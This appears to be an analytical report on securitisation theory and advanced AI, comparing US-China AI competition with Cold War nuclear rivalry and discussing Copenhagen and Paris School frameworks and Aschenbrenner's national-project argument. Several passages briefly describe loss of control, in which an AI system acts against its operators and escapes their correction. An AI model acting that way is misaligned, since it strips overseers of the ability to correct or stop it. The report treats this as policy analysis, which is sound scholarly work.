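# Securitisation of Advanced AI and the Limits of Cold War Arms Race Analogies

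## Advanced AI, the Cold War and the terms needed to compare them

Securitisation is the process by which leaders present an issue as a threat to survival and an audience accepts it as one, making extraordinary measures seem justified. For advanced AI, the question is how a country's armed forces, intelligence services and security ministries could come to treat powerful AI systems as threats rather than assets, and how far they have already done so. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union raced to build nuclear weapons, deterred each other from using them, and eventually negotiated limits. It is unclear how much of the same logic will apply to AI, which rival states want but private companies build.

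Advanced AI means the most capable general AI systems of the day and their expected successors, up to superintelligence, which is AI that clearly exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. No existing system is superintelligent. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) define the term slightly more strictly, as AI "vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks". They are an AI safety researcher, a former head of Google and the founder of a data company, and they argue that states need a strategy for superintelligence now.

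Economists call electricity a general-purpose technology because it has uses across the whole economy. AI belongs in the same class, whereas nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military hardware. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear past, and reports this difference as one of the critics' main objections to such comparisons.

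### What a model is, and what it takes to build one

An advanced AI model is a very long list of numbers together with a procedure for applying them. The procedure takes in text, performs multiplications and additions using the numbers, and produces a prediction of what should come next. Repeating that step many times can produce an essay, a computer program, or a series of commands for other software to carry out. A model that works through a task by issuing such commands is called an agent.

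The numbers start out random. During training, a company's computers process an enormous body of text, compare each prediction with what came next, and adjust the numbers slightly to reduce the error. Later stages score the model's attempts at tasks, such as repairing a faulty program, and adjust the numbers to favour whatever earned higher scores. The learned numbers that make up the trained model are called the model weights. Nobody writes them by hand, and nobody can yet predict from them what the model will do in every situation. This is one reason people worry about loss of control, a situation in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot stop or correct it.

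Training an advanced AI model requires compute, data and researchers. Compute, the hardware and processing time used to train and run AI, is the most expensive of the three and the easiest for outsiders to observe. A decade ago, a handful of chips could train a leading model. Somala and Bye's *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (2026) reports that it now takes tens of thousands. Data includes text, code, practice tasks with checkable answers and, increasingly, the output of other models. Researchers decide how to combine these resources, and they take their knowledge with them when they change employer. Most organisations that can assemble all three at the highest level are frontier companies, private firms that train models at or near the limit of current capability. The Manhattan Project, by contrast, was the US government's wartime programme to build an atomic bomb, and it consumed 0.4%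 of American GDP, according to Hendrycks and colleagues.

A model's weights are expensive to produce, but they are stored as computer files. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, designed its next flagship model with roughly 3 trillion weights, the numbers a model learns in training, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). At one byte per weight, they would take up about three terabytes, which fits on a hard drive sold in electronics shops.

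Copying a model's weights differs from stealing a bomb. A thief who steals a bomb gains only one, and the owner will probably notice it is missing. A thief who copies weights leaves the original in place, perhaps with no sign of the theft, and can make as many further copies as storage allows. Stealing weapon designs is a closer parallel. Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project, and the philosopher Toby Ord, whose work Hatz reviews, concludes from this that even security on that scale would not keep the key ideas of AI from leaking to rivals. But Soviet engineers with stolen designs still had to produce plutonium and build a device around it, whereas stolen weights are already a finished model.

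A thief without much compute gets only part of the benefit of stealing an AI model, because running one copy takes a modest number of good chips, but running a million at once takes data centres. The stolen model also becomes outdated quickly, and the thief doesn't get the people, data or hardware that will produce next year's model.

Theft is only one way capability spreads. Some developers release "open-weight" models, whose weights anyone can download, and no one can recall the files once they have been widely copied. Developers can also use distillation, training their own model on answers generated by a more capable one, which transfers part of its capability even though the weights never leave their owner's servers. The practice is widespread enough to be documented in Chinese academic papers, patents, recruitment notices and other records. Reuters reviewed more than 300 of these documents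 and found increasingly sophisticated use of American models' output, as reported in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

### The competition in late 2026

*Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes the American frontier as largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with xAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia also building models. The Chinese field is less concentrated. DeepSeek began as a side project at a hedge fund and Z.ai as a spin-off from Tsinghua University, while Moonshot AI, Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu and many others have their own model families. In June 2026, the food-delivery company Meituan released a model that quickly became among the most used on a large model marketplace. American companies mostly keep their model weights private and sell access, whereas Chinese companies often publish theirs,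 a strategy that the German broadcaster DW attributes partly to American restrictions on the sale of advanced chips.

Chinese models are some months behind American ones, though the exact gap depends on how it is measured. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, combines many tests into a single index and measures how long after an American model a Chinese one reached the same level. From 2023 to the end of 2025, the lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to fourteen. In a related comparison for 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models from any country have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average.

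CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April and placed it about eight months behind. The tests DeepSeek chose had suggested about two months. CAISI's figure deserves more weight for that model because CAISI fixed its list of tests in advance and included some that are not public, which are harder for a developer to prepare for. The figure does not establish how far behind China as a whole is, because stronger Chinese models followed. ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on one independent index in July, then fell to ninth by mid-September as American companies released new models.

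A single percentage can mislead as a measure of the gap between US and Chinese AI, because the gap varies by test. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run China Daily, put the difference in performance at around 3 percent. The difference is that small on some tests. In CAISI's results, DeepSeek's model scored 97% on a set of competition mathematics problems and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On a set of difficult hacking challenges, which a security agency has more reason to care about, their estimated scores were 32% and 71% respectively.

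The hardware gap is far wider. Nvidia, an American company, designs the chips that most developers want, and US export controls bar Chinese buyers from the best of them. Huawei is the main Chinese alternative. Somala and Bye estimate that Huawei's flagship AI chip for 2026 has about a seventh of the throughput of Nvidia's B300, and that Huawei will make 1.5 million chips this year, compared with about six million for Nvidia. Huawei's manufacturing partner cannot pack transistors as densely as Nvidia's can, and the export controls also cover the machines it would need to do so.

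In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate that a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world. They counted the cooling units on the campus's roofs in satellite photographs, worked out how much electricity the computers inside could draw, and then used sales figures to help estimate how many chips were running. The result was the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, a common unit for computing capacity. Their 90% range is wide, from 36,000 to 141,000, but even the top of it is only about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity. Cottier and Bye found only two Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger, and Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates its capital cost at $6.4 billion.

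Chinese developers are only months behind despite having so much less hardware, partly because they do not rely on Chinese hardware alone. The LessWrong post *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) separates what China produces for itself (chips, talent, data) from what it draws from the United States, including smuggled chips, espionage and distillation. Chinese companies also rent Nvidia chips in data centres abroad, which a comparison of sites inside each country leaves out. A serious model can be trained entirely on Chinese chips, as Gul notes Meituan did with LongCat 2.0, but this is still unusual enough to be news.

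Chinese developers now face tighter limits on both American computing power and the distillation of American models. Since 19 November 2026, a US Commerce Department rule has required licences, with the aim of restricting Chinese companies' access to large amounts of advanced American computing power overseas. American developers have also got better at blocking distillation. According to people familiar with the matter cited by the Business Times, these safeguards helped to delay Z.ai's flagship, and Moonshot expects the six months between its major releases to stretch to a year or more if it loses all access to foreign compute. The sources are anonymous, and a company that misses a deadline has an incentive to blame outside causes. If they are right, the Chinese lag depends considerably on American policy and could widen even if American models do not improve.

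### The Cold War in outline

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, dropped two on Japan the following month, and was the only state with the weapon until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. In 1946 the United States proposed, in the Baruch Plan, that an international body take over all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union refused, and one study that Hatz reviews concludes that the Soviet government saw the offer as an attempt to cement American dominance. Both countries went on to build hydrogen bombs, long-range missiles and missile submarines, and by the mid-1960s they had tens of thousands of warheads between them. In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and for thirteen days the two countries came closer to nuclear war than at any other time. The following year they set up a direct communications link and joined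 Britain in banning nuclear tests everywhere except underground. More treaties followed until the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, though the Soviet stockpile kept growing into the 1980s.

### From classification to policy

How officials classify AI strongly influences which Cold War tools seem natural to them. Suppose a rival country finishes a very large data centre. Officials who regard AI as a general-purpose technology will see the data centre much as they would a competitor's new power station, and will want to build more of their own. Those who regard the data centre as a weapons plant will think about outpacing it, threatening it or bargaining over it. Those who worry most about loss of control will see a hazard that would be just as dangerous at home. They will favour inspections, licences and the authority to halt a training run, which they can most easily apply to their own country's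 companies.

Hendrycks and colleagues base much of their policy programme on an analogy. They reject comparisons of AI with electricity, ordinary software and the printing press, which they think understate the danger to national security, and instead compare it with nuclear, chemical and biological technology. They liken AI chips to uranium and conclude that states should track and restrict them. They also treat rival states as threats and argue that each should deter the others' bids for dominance by threatening to sabotage them, a proposal they would have had little reason to make if they had started from electricity. They call the resulting condition Mutual Assured AI Malfunction.

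The third kind of threat Hendrycks and colleagues discuss, after rival states and terrorists, is AI that escapes human control, which fits the Cold War pattern less well. They bring it under deterrence by arguing that a state which loses control of its AI endangers every other state, so the others have grounds to threaten the project beforehand. This argument is coherent but limited, because a threat works on the people who run a project and has to work before they lose control.

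Governments can also hold more than one view of AI at once. In September 2026 China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, published an article warning that AI could endanger the country's political and ideological security, and named Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT as systems that make software flaws easier to find and turn into weapons. ABC News reports that China's top leaders want AI development to speed up, while also speaking of the need to control its risks. These positions are consistent if the danger lies in what Chen called "hostile forces" using the technology. Cold War governments thought about warheads in much the same way, seeing their own as protection against the threat from the other side's.

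Loss of control means that an AI system pursues a course of action nobody has chosen. A nuclear warhead could go off by accident or fall into the hands of an officer without authority to fire it, but it could not do this. A security agency that believes an AI system might do so has a reason to restrain its own country's developers, whatever a rival country does.

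## Securitisation: how an issue becomes a security matter

An official who believes something is dangerous usually has to persuade other people before the government will do anything unusual about it. As the Cold War ended, researchers at a peace institute in Copenhagen developed a theory of how officials do this. Ole Wæver's *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995) contains the central idea, and Wæver, Barry Buzan and Jaap de Wilde expanded it into a full framework in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). Other scholars call the group the Copenhagen School.

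### The Copenhagen School's account

Wæver borrowed from the philosopher J. L. Austin, who pointed out that some sentences perform an act instead of describing something, as when someone names a ship or says "I do" at a wedding. Wæver argues that a leader who says "security" also performs an act. A head of government who calls a problem a matter of national security claims a special right to use whatever means will stop it, such as secrecy, conscription or limits on rights that normally hold. The claim is powerful because it invokes a threat that could destroy a state's political order and so make all its other decisions irrelevant.

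Baele and Thomson, in *Securitization Theory*, use the Covid-19 pandemic to show how the parts of the theory fit together. In March 2020 President Emmanuel Macron declared France to be "at war" with the virus. Macron was the securitising actor, the one who declares the threat. The virus was the existential threat, and the French nation was the referent object, the thing whose survival was at stake. The audience was the people Macron had to convince, and the extraordinary measures included a lockdown that no French government could have imposed in ordinary times. Sweden's leaders mostly avoided such language and appealed to individual responsibility instead. Securitisation theorists study how people come to agree that something is a security threat and what follows when they do. They leave it to others to judge how dangerous the virus was.

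Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde sort issues into three groups. Governments take no interest in a non-politicised issue. They handle a politicised one through ordinary budgets, laws and public argument, and a securitised one as an emergency that overrides the usual rules. An issue's group does not depend on danger alone. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) points out that traffic accidents kill many more people each year than terrorism does, yet only terrorism has served to justify mass surveillance and the suspension of civil rights. Issues can move between groups in either direction.

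A leader who declares an existential threat makes a securitising move, and the issue becomes securitised when the audience accepts the claim. *Extraordinary or Ordinary Emergency Measures* (Floyd, 2016) shows that the 1998 book contains conflicting answers on whether anyone must then use emergency powers. One passage lists emergency action among the components of securitisation, while another requires only that the claim gain enough support to make such action possible. If a parliament accepted that a threat justified emergency powers but the government never used them, the issue would be securitised under the second passage but not the first. In this report, a completed securitisation includes both acceptance and emergency measures, because measures are much easier to observe than a change of mind.

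The Copenhagen School divides the conditions that help a securitising claim succeed into internal and external ones. *Securitization as a context-changing speech act* (Vuori, 2025) defends this division against later critics. Internally, the speaker has to describe a threat to survival, a point of no return and a way out if people act in time. Externally, the speaker needs a position of authority, and it helps if the threat resembles things that people already fear. For example, a defence minister with photographs of enemy missiles would find it easier to persuade an audience than a backbencher worried about soil erosion.

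### Context and audience

The political scientist Thierry Balzacq thinks the Copenhagen account overstates the power of words. He sees a securitising move as an attempt at persuasion whose result depends on the circumstances, the audience's outlook and the power of both speaker and listeners. McDonald, in *Securitization and the Construction of Security*, adds that the framework covers only what dominant actors say at the moment they intervene, which leaves out whatever prepared people to believe them. An American president who declared war on terrorism on 10 September 2001 would have got far less support from Congress than one who did so a few days later.

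Wæver replies, as Vuori recounts it, that leaders choose whether to speak of security, and that attributing the outcome to circumstances excuses them from responsibility for that choice. A full account of the context would also have to include nearly every interaction between the people involved, and would then no longer be a theory. Vuori's own solution is to separate two effects of speech. A securitising move may frighten or persuade people, which depends heavily on context, and it may change who has the right to do what, as when a legislature grants emergency powers. The distinction helps because a legislature can grant those powers even if few of its members are frightened.

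The original theory is weakest in its account of the audience. Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka (2016), in *'Securitization' revisited*, note that the 1998 book never explains how a researcher could tell whether an audience has accepted a claim, and that many cases involve several possible audiences. They recommend looking for the "enabling audience", whose agreement empowers the government to act. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the British prime minister, Tony Blair, failed to win over the public but won the vote in Parliament, which was the enabling audience, so the invasion went ahead.

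### Routine and secrecy

Didier Bigo, Jef Huysmans and others, often grouped as the Paris School, study what police, border agencies and other security professionals do every day, and the technology they use, rather than speeches. Balzacq and colleagues (2010) describe security as the result of many scattered practices, with no core meaning or verbal formula. Suppose an interior ministry connects its asylum records to a police database, and its staff then start treating asylum seekers as possible suspects. This happens though no minister has called asylum seekers a threat and no audience has accepted that they are one. Huysmans calls such steps "little security nothings", which are each too small to notice but together can turn an issue into a security matter.

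Wæver asks how Huysmans can tell that such a step is about security. Without the distinctive claim of an existential threat, the connected databases might be ordinary administration. The Paris School has no clear answer to this fair question. But its approach catches slow changes that a search through speeches would miss, which is useful because security agencies give few speeches.

Floyd proposes a compromise with three conditions: someone identifies a threat that justifies a response, that person or a subordinate then changes their behaviour, and they cite the threat to justify the change. The change can be ordinary. The third condition addresses a problem with Mark Salter's earlier proposal, which took new executive powers as the sign of securitisation, even though officials may have wanted those powers anyway. Floyd also distinguishes people who can act on a threat from people who can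 only ask others to act. A campaign group that calls something an existential threat makes a "securitising request", and becomes part of a securitisation only if someone with power responds.

Floyd's version leaves no role for an audience's consent. Floyd treats the audience as whoever the speaker addresses, which may be the aggressor. If a government warns an aggressor and the aggressor backs down, the audience has accepted the speech act and the government no longer needs to act. Vuori objects that this reduces securitisation to the speaker's own acts. The objection is important in a democracy, where it matters greatly whether a legislature agreed.

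Secret measures are a problem for any theory that requires acceptance, because people cannot have agreed to an agency reading their letters if they do not know about it. In the 1998 book, Buzan and his co-authors address this problem for established fields such as defence and intelligence with the idea of institutionalised securitisation. The public accepted long ago that some work in these fields must be secret, and officials can rely on that acceptance without arguing each case again. This explains why nobody debates the existence of a secret weapons budget, but it works less well when an agency extends old secrecy to a new subject, because nobody outside the agency has agreed to the extension.

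In that situation the audience must be small. Critical Legal Thinking allows the audience to consist of other political, economic or military elites. Floyd observes that nobody can carry out a security policy alone, so even a secret measure requires orders. These usually include a reason, in the form "do this to deal with that". Evidence therefore exists, though researchers may have to wait decades to read it.

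The same reasoning helps with authoritarian states. Claire Wilkinson, who studied Kyrgyzstan, objected that the theory presumes European ideas of state and society, and critics doubt that the line between normal and extraordinary politics means much where the government faces few legal limits. Baele and Thomson counter these objections with Vuori's earlier work on China, which found the theory usable once the researcher changes who counts as the audience and what counts as extraordinary. In China, the relevant audience will often be inside the party and the bureaucracy.

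### Desecuritisation

Desecuritisation means moving an issue from emergency treatment back to ordinary political bargaining. Wæver usually preferred it, summing up his view as "less security, more politics". His main reason was that the people who declare emergencies also gain power from them. In communist Eastern Europe, for example, rulers could suppress almost any contact with the West by calling it a threat to the system, so an open challenge gave them an excuse for repression.

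West Germany pursued détente, a deliberate relaxation of tension with the East, to give the Eastern regimes less excuse to invoke security. It accepted the existing order in Europe in the hope of changing it, since regimes that felt safer might call fewer things a threat. Negotiations over human rights then became, in effect, negotiations over how much contact a government could block in the name of security. In 1989 the regimes collapsed from within. They had survived earlier crises because a new leader called for order and the elite obeyed, but this time nobody was willing to make the call. Wæver describes this as a failed speech act. He credits détente only with softening the system beforehand, which seems right, since economic failure and Soviet policy also contributed.

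He applied the same caution to the environment. Calling pollution a security threat can raise money and attention, but it also brings in the habits of national defence, which put the state in charge and assume an enemy to resist. Security policy grew out of contests between states trying to impose their will on each other, and pollution has no enemy behind it. AI is hard to classify because a rival army's use of it fits the older pattern, while an AI accident looks more like pollution.

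Research on disease gives Wæver some support. According to Stefan Elbe's work, as summarised by Baele and Thomson, treating HIV/AIDS as a security issue brought in resources but favoured national responses over international cooperation. It also pushed the response towards military and intelligence organisations that could override patients' civil liberties.

Wæver's preference for desecuritisation was never absolute, and other scholars think he overstated the harm of securitisation. Some argue that a real emergency may need emergency measures, and Floyd has set out criteria for when securitisation would be morally right. In *Transformative securitization*, Holm and Dreyer examined how Denmark and Norway responded to Covid-19, Russia's invasion of Ukraine and climate change. They found that some responses strengthened the executive and narrowed debate, while climate politics involved more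 citizens and focused more on the long term. This is weak evidence against Wæver, because both countries are small, stable democracies and climate campaigners mostly make what Floyd would call requests. Whether desecuritisation is better depends largely on whether ordinary politics can deal with the danger in time.

### Macrosecuritisation

In 1995 Wæver held that the concept of security refers to the state, and that "international security" had no comparable tradition behind it. He and Buzan later broadened this view in *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations* (2009), which introduced the term macrosecuritisation for securitisation on behalf of a referent object larger than a state, such as a civilisation or humanity as a whole.

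Humanity has no parliament that could serve as the audience and accept such a claim, and only states have the police, armies and budgets to act on one. A macrosecuritisation therefore works through national securitisations and ties them together. During the Cold War, American leaders could present a war in Korea, aid to Greece and loyalty checks on civil servants as parts of one struggle to save the free world. The Soviet leadership likewise presented capitalism as the threat. Opponents of nuclear weapons in both blocs argued instead that the weapons themselves endangered everyone. Their claim had the larger referent object but much less success, because each government could agree that nuclear war would be a catastrophe and still conclude that the other side was the problem. The claim that AI endangers humanity is of the same type.

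### A checklist, applied to terrorism after 2001

Baele and Thomson report that securitisation researchers rarely explain how they selected the speeches they analyse, so two researchers could easily reach different conclusions about the same events. Five tests make these conclusions easier to check.

1. Someone with authority over the response declares that a particular thing threatens the survival of a referent object.
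2. The audience whose consent the response needs gives it, for example in a vote, a court order or, for a secret measure, a signature.
3. Officials do something that they did not do before.
4. They justify the change by the threat they declared.
5. The measure is exceptional. In a democracy, following Floyd, this means a new law made for the threat, new emergency powers, or existing emergency powers turned on a new kind of problem.

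An issue that passes only the first test is the subject of a securitising move. One that passes the first four is being handled as a security matter by ordinary means. Floyd would count it as securitised, but a strict reader of the 1998 book would not. An issue that passes all five is a completed securitisation. Passing the third test alone proves little, but the Paris School would look for it, and it may be an early sign of wider securitisation.

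American policy on terrorism passes the first test, with a reservation. Before 11 September 2001, the United States treated terrorism largely as a crime and tried the 1993 World Trade Center bombers in an ordinary federal court. The day after the 2001 attacks, President George W. Bush called them "acts of war" and said that freedom and democracy were under attack. Al-Qaeda could not have conquered the United States, so the claim about survival concerned a way of life more than the state. The claim became more literal when officials began to warn of terrorists with nuclear or biological weapons.

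Congress consented quickly. On 14 September it authorised the use of force with one vote against, and in October it widened surveillance powers through the Patriot Act, which passed the Senate by 98 votes to 1. The government's behaviour changed just as fast. American forces invaded Afghanistan, and from January 2002 the military held prisoners without trial at Guantánamo Bay. Ristroph and Jaffer write in *Democracy and Homeland Security* that the government also gained far more authority to monitor people at home.

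Officials justified all of this by terrorism, but the fourth test is less clearly met than that suggests, because the Justice Department had sought some of the Patriot Act's powers for years. A false justification can also work. Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka open their review with the example of Bush persuading a majority of Americans that Saddam Hussein had usable weapons of mass destruction.

Detention without trial easily passes the fifth test, but the secret measures are more instructive. In October 2001 Bush authorised the National Security Agency to intercept some communications inside the United States without the court warrants that the law required. The programme had no public audience until the *New York Times* revealed it in December 2005. It did have an inner audience, because its procedure called for the attorney general's signature. In March 2004 the acting attorney general,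 James Comey, refused to sign. Bush renewed the programme anyway, then agreed to change it when senior officials prepared to resign. Congress gave much of the surveillance a legal basis in 2008. Judged in 2003, the programme passes the second test only if a handful of lawyers count as an audience, and the later refusal to sign suggests that they should.

Desecuritisation has been partial. Congress ended the bulk collection of Americans' telephone records in 2015, but the September 2001 authorisation of force was still law twenty years after it passed.

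## Framing AI as a national asset and as a danger to humanity

People who call advanced AI a security matter disagree about what the threat is and whom to protect, whereas American leaders in September 2001 agreed on both. Some fear that a rival state will build the best systems first. They treat their own state as the referent object, the rival's lead as the threat, and AI as an asset to win. Others see the technology itself as a threat to humanity, and their own country's lead does little to reassure them.

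These framings can lead officials to opposite concerns about the same decision. Suppose an American company wants six months to test a model that it thinks may be dangerous. An official who fears China's progress will worry about the delay, while one who fears losing control of AI will ask whether six months is long enough.

### The language of American officials and scientists

In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) looked for both framings in 25 American texts: government documents, statements by scientists and other experts, and articles from CNN and the *New York Times*. They tagged passages with 30 codes, such as "adversary" and "regulation", then counted how often each code appeared and which codes appeared together.

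Researchers found that officials make security claims in two ways, which they call grammars. In the threat grammar, an official identifies an adversary, stresses urgency and justifies exceptional measures. In the risk grammar, an official describes conditions that could lead to harm and asks for precautions such as testing and monitoring. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, used the threat grammar in its 2019 report, which mentioned China 696 times. President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI mostly used the risk grammar. Militarisation accounted for 10.7% of the researchers' codings of the commission's report and 1.6% of their codings of the order. Regulation accounted for 3.3% and 20.3%, respectively.

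The choice of grammar is separate from whom to protect. Biden's order used the risk grammar to protect the nation. Scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western researchers, used it to protect humanity. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, used the threat grammar for humanity in 2023, when it ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Most of the experts' statements, unlike most of the government's, took humanity as the referent object.

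The sample is small and the researchers picked it by hand. A national security commission could also be expected to write about armies. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells suggest that political party may matter too, since most of the threat documents date from Donald Trump's first term, but they call the evidence inconclusive, and a Trump order from 2020 fits the risk pattern better. Their counts measure only whether people declared a threat, not whether anyone with power accepted the claim or did anything exceptional about it.

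### Security language in China

Zeng (2021), in *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China*, studied official Chinese discourse on AI and concluded that the central government was securitising AI to mobilise a domestic audience of local governments, companies, intellectuals and the general public. Beijing needs to persuade them because its national AI plans are broad, and local governments write their own strategies together with companies. A city official choosing between funding an AI park and a hospital has more reason to fund the park if the leadership has called AI a matter of national security. The appeal works partly because Chinese leaders have long worried about technological backwardness and the survival of the regime.

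Zeng warns that the language used to rally local officials may also turn China's AI industry inward and put off the foreign partners it needs, which would damage China's ambition to lead. Subsidies and industrial parks are ordinary policy, so a strict reader of the Copenhagen School would call the strategy a securitising move with largely economic aims, rather than a completed securitisation. Forsyth, who reviewed a book by Zeng in the *Journal of Indo-Pacific Affairs*, finds strong evidence in it that Chinese AI policy has many strands, but is less persuaded that the policy lacks a unified direction.

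The Chinese government also sees AI as a danger, though mainly to itself. *ChatGPT as a security threat* (Zeng, 2025) describes how the American chatbot's success made Chinese officials fear both falling behind and losing ideological control, and how they responded with rules for generative AI. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) finds that policy has alternated between control and growth since 2017, depending on how strong China's leaders believe its technology and economy are.

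Chinese leaders also use the language of humanity. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping told a conference that countries should promote AI "for humanity" and build a fair global system to govern it. The Strategist's *Keep an eye on China's AI governance offensive* (2026) dismisses such efforts as largely self-serving, a way to catch up and to export illiberal values. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), from MIRI, an American institute that campaigns against building superintelligence, is more hopeful. It cites China's AI safety body, CnAISDA, and one of its leaders, the computer scientist Andrew Yao, who has warned of "existential risks" from AI. Xi's speech alone is weak evidence of sincerity, because a country that is behind benefits from shared rules and technology. Self-interest explains Yao's warning less well, but he does not make Chinese policy, so in Floyd's terms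 his warning is a securitising request.

### Aschenbrenner's case for a national project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee who founded an AI investment firm, made the best-known case for the national framing in the essay *Situational Awareness* (2024). It forecasts that AI systems will soon be able to do the work of AI researchers. Huge numbers of copies could then improve AI much faster than people can, and superintelligence might follow within about a year. Aschenbrenner believes the first state to have it could overpower any rival, even one with nuclear weapons. If so, a lead of a few months could decide which state prevails.

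Aschenbrenner argues that the companies could suddenly lose that lead because they cannot keep out a determined intelligence service. He worries most about China stealing the weights of an automated researcher just before progress accelerates sharply. He also argues that a private company should not decide alone what to do with such power. He therefore predicts that the American government will take charge of a national project similar to the Manhattan Project, and recommends that it do so.

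Aschenbrenner also takes loss of control seriously, but thinks researchers can learn to make AI systems do what people intend if they have some time at the critical moment. The United States could spend six months on safety if it had a lead of a year or two, but not if its lead were only two months. This gives people who fear the technology a good reason to want their side ahead, provided that the leader would slow down. Governments do not always do so. The Manhattan Project continued after American officials had learned that Germany was nowhere near a bomb.

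### The reply from securitisation theory

Critics who draw on securitisation theory reply that Aschenbrenner presents a choice as a fact, and that his essay helps to bring about the securitisation it predicts. They argue that national framings tend to prevail over those that stress the danger to humanity, and that states then fail to deal with that danger. They add that experts can influence which framing prevails, and conclude that AI experts should resist the national one.

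The historical claim rests on the work of Nathan Sears, a political scientist who finished a dissertation on the subject shortly before his death in 2023. *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, a memorial page, reproduces its abstract. Sears asked why states so rarely take extraordinary action to protect humanity, a pattern he called macrosecuritisation failure. His main cases were the attempt to put atomic energy under international control (1942–46), the Biological Weapons Convention (1968–72) and AI since 2014. He argued that because no world government can act for humanity, the great powers have to agree. They can agree when they see humanity as the thing to protect, but when each thinks first of national survival, they fear each other more than the common danger. Sears expected the outcome to depend on how stable the distribution of power was, which domestic groups influenced the state, and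 what its leaders believed.

National framing and failure often go together in Sears's cases, but this does not show that the framing caused the failure. In 1946 the Americans and Soviets distrusted each other, and distrust alone could have led both governments to talk about national survival and to reject international control. If it did, a different framing would not have saved the Baruch Plan. Part of the critics' case is also true only by definition. Sears counts a case as a failure when states respond too weakly to remove the danger, so failure always leaves the danger in place. The claim that national framing produces failure still needs historical evidence.

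The best test would be a case with the same rivalry but a different framing. The Biological Weapons Convention comes closest, because the superpowers agreed on it during the Cold War. But Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point out that states gave up their biological weapons for reasons of national interest before negotiating the treaty. The United States ended its own programme partly to keep such weapons from spreading to its adversaries. National security reasoning helped produce the treaty, which was only a partial success because the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its programme.

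*Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) builds on Sears's explanation of these failures but puts more weight on the nature of the bomb. When scientists invented it, people disagreed about whether it endangered humanity. President Harry Truman was only half persuaded, and Stalin seems never to have considered international control. By the time the danger was widely recognised, states had organised their defences around the bomb and giving it up had become very difficult. The bomb is also widely thought to make major wars rarer but far worse if they happen. People alive today therefore get most of the benefit and leave much of the risk to later generations.

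The same incentive could apply to AI even if nobody mentioned national security. *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, the author's summary, borrows an image from the AI critics Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. In it, companies climb a ladder in the dark. Each rung pays five times as much as the one below, except the top one, which kills everyone. Nobody knows where the top is, so companies are always tempted to climb one more rung.

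Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, blame the system of sovereign states. Drawing on the nuclear talks of the 1940s and the climate talks of 1987–1992, they argue that policymakers working within this system come to treat such dangers as something humanity can live with indefinitely. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, thinks that nuclear states cling to deterrence because its routines give them a stable sense of who they are. All of these causes could operate alongside the one Sears proposes, but the more of the failure they explain, the less difference a change of framing would have made.

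The critics have a better argument from timing. In 1946 the Soviet Union had little reason to give up its bomb project while the United States kept its bombs. Today neither the United States nor China has superintelligence or can be sure of getting it first, so both might prefer that nobody build it. Governments also have no superintelligent systems to dismantle, so they could act before the technology becomes entrenched. But less capable AI is already spreading through the economy, and every company that depends on it has an interest in the next model.

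#### How much experts can change

History has examples both for and against the claim that experts influence which framing wins. Scientists persuaded governments to act on the ozone hole, and their warnings about nuclear winter, the cooling that smoke from burning cities could cause, changed how people thought about nuclear war. But the physicists who wanted international control of atomic energy lost to officials who wanted an American lead. Edward Teller, another physicist, spent decades arguing for an American lead and helped spread exaggerated claims about Soviet capabilities. Experts may have the most influence when what they ask for requires little sacrifice. Manufacturers could replace the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, but superintelligence has no obvious substitute that would give its owner the same power.

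The American documents are also discouraging, because they resemble the scientists' texts less than they would if expert opinion decided the matter. But AI experts have an advantage that climate scientists lacked. The heads of several frontier companies have publicly accepted that their products might endanger humanity, and it is hard for an industry to take that back.

Even if the critics are right about history and influence, whether every expert should resist the national framing depends on what happens if they resist and lose. Some people who share the critics' fears argue for working with security officials, since an American administration that distrusts talk of AI safety may listen to its own generals. The atomic scientists' experience is a warning against this, because those who worked inside the security system lost much of their influence once they began to object.

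The critics also hoped that superintelligence would be too expensive to build without a national project, so avoiding securitisation would delay it. This argument is now much weaker, because private companies have paid for the largest data centres themselves and the race has continued without a Manhattan Project.

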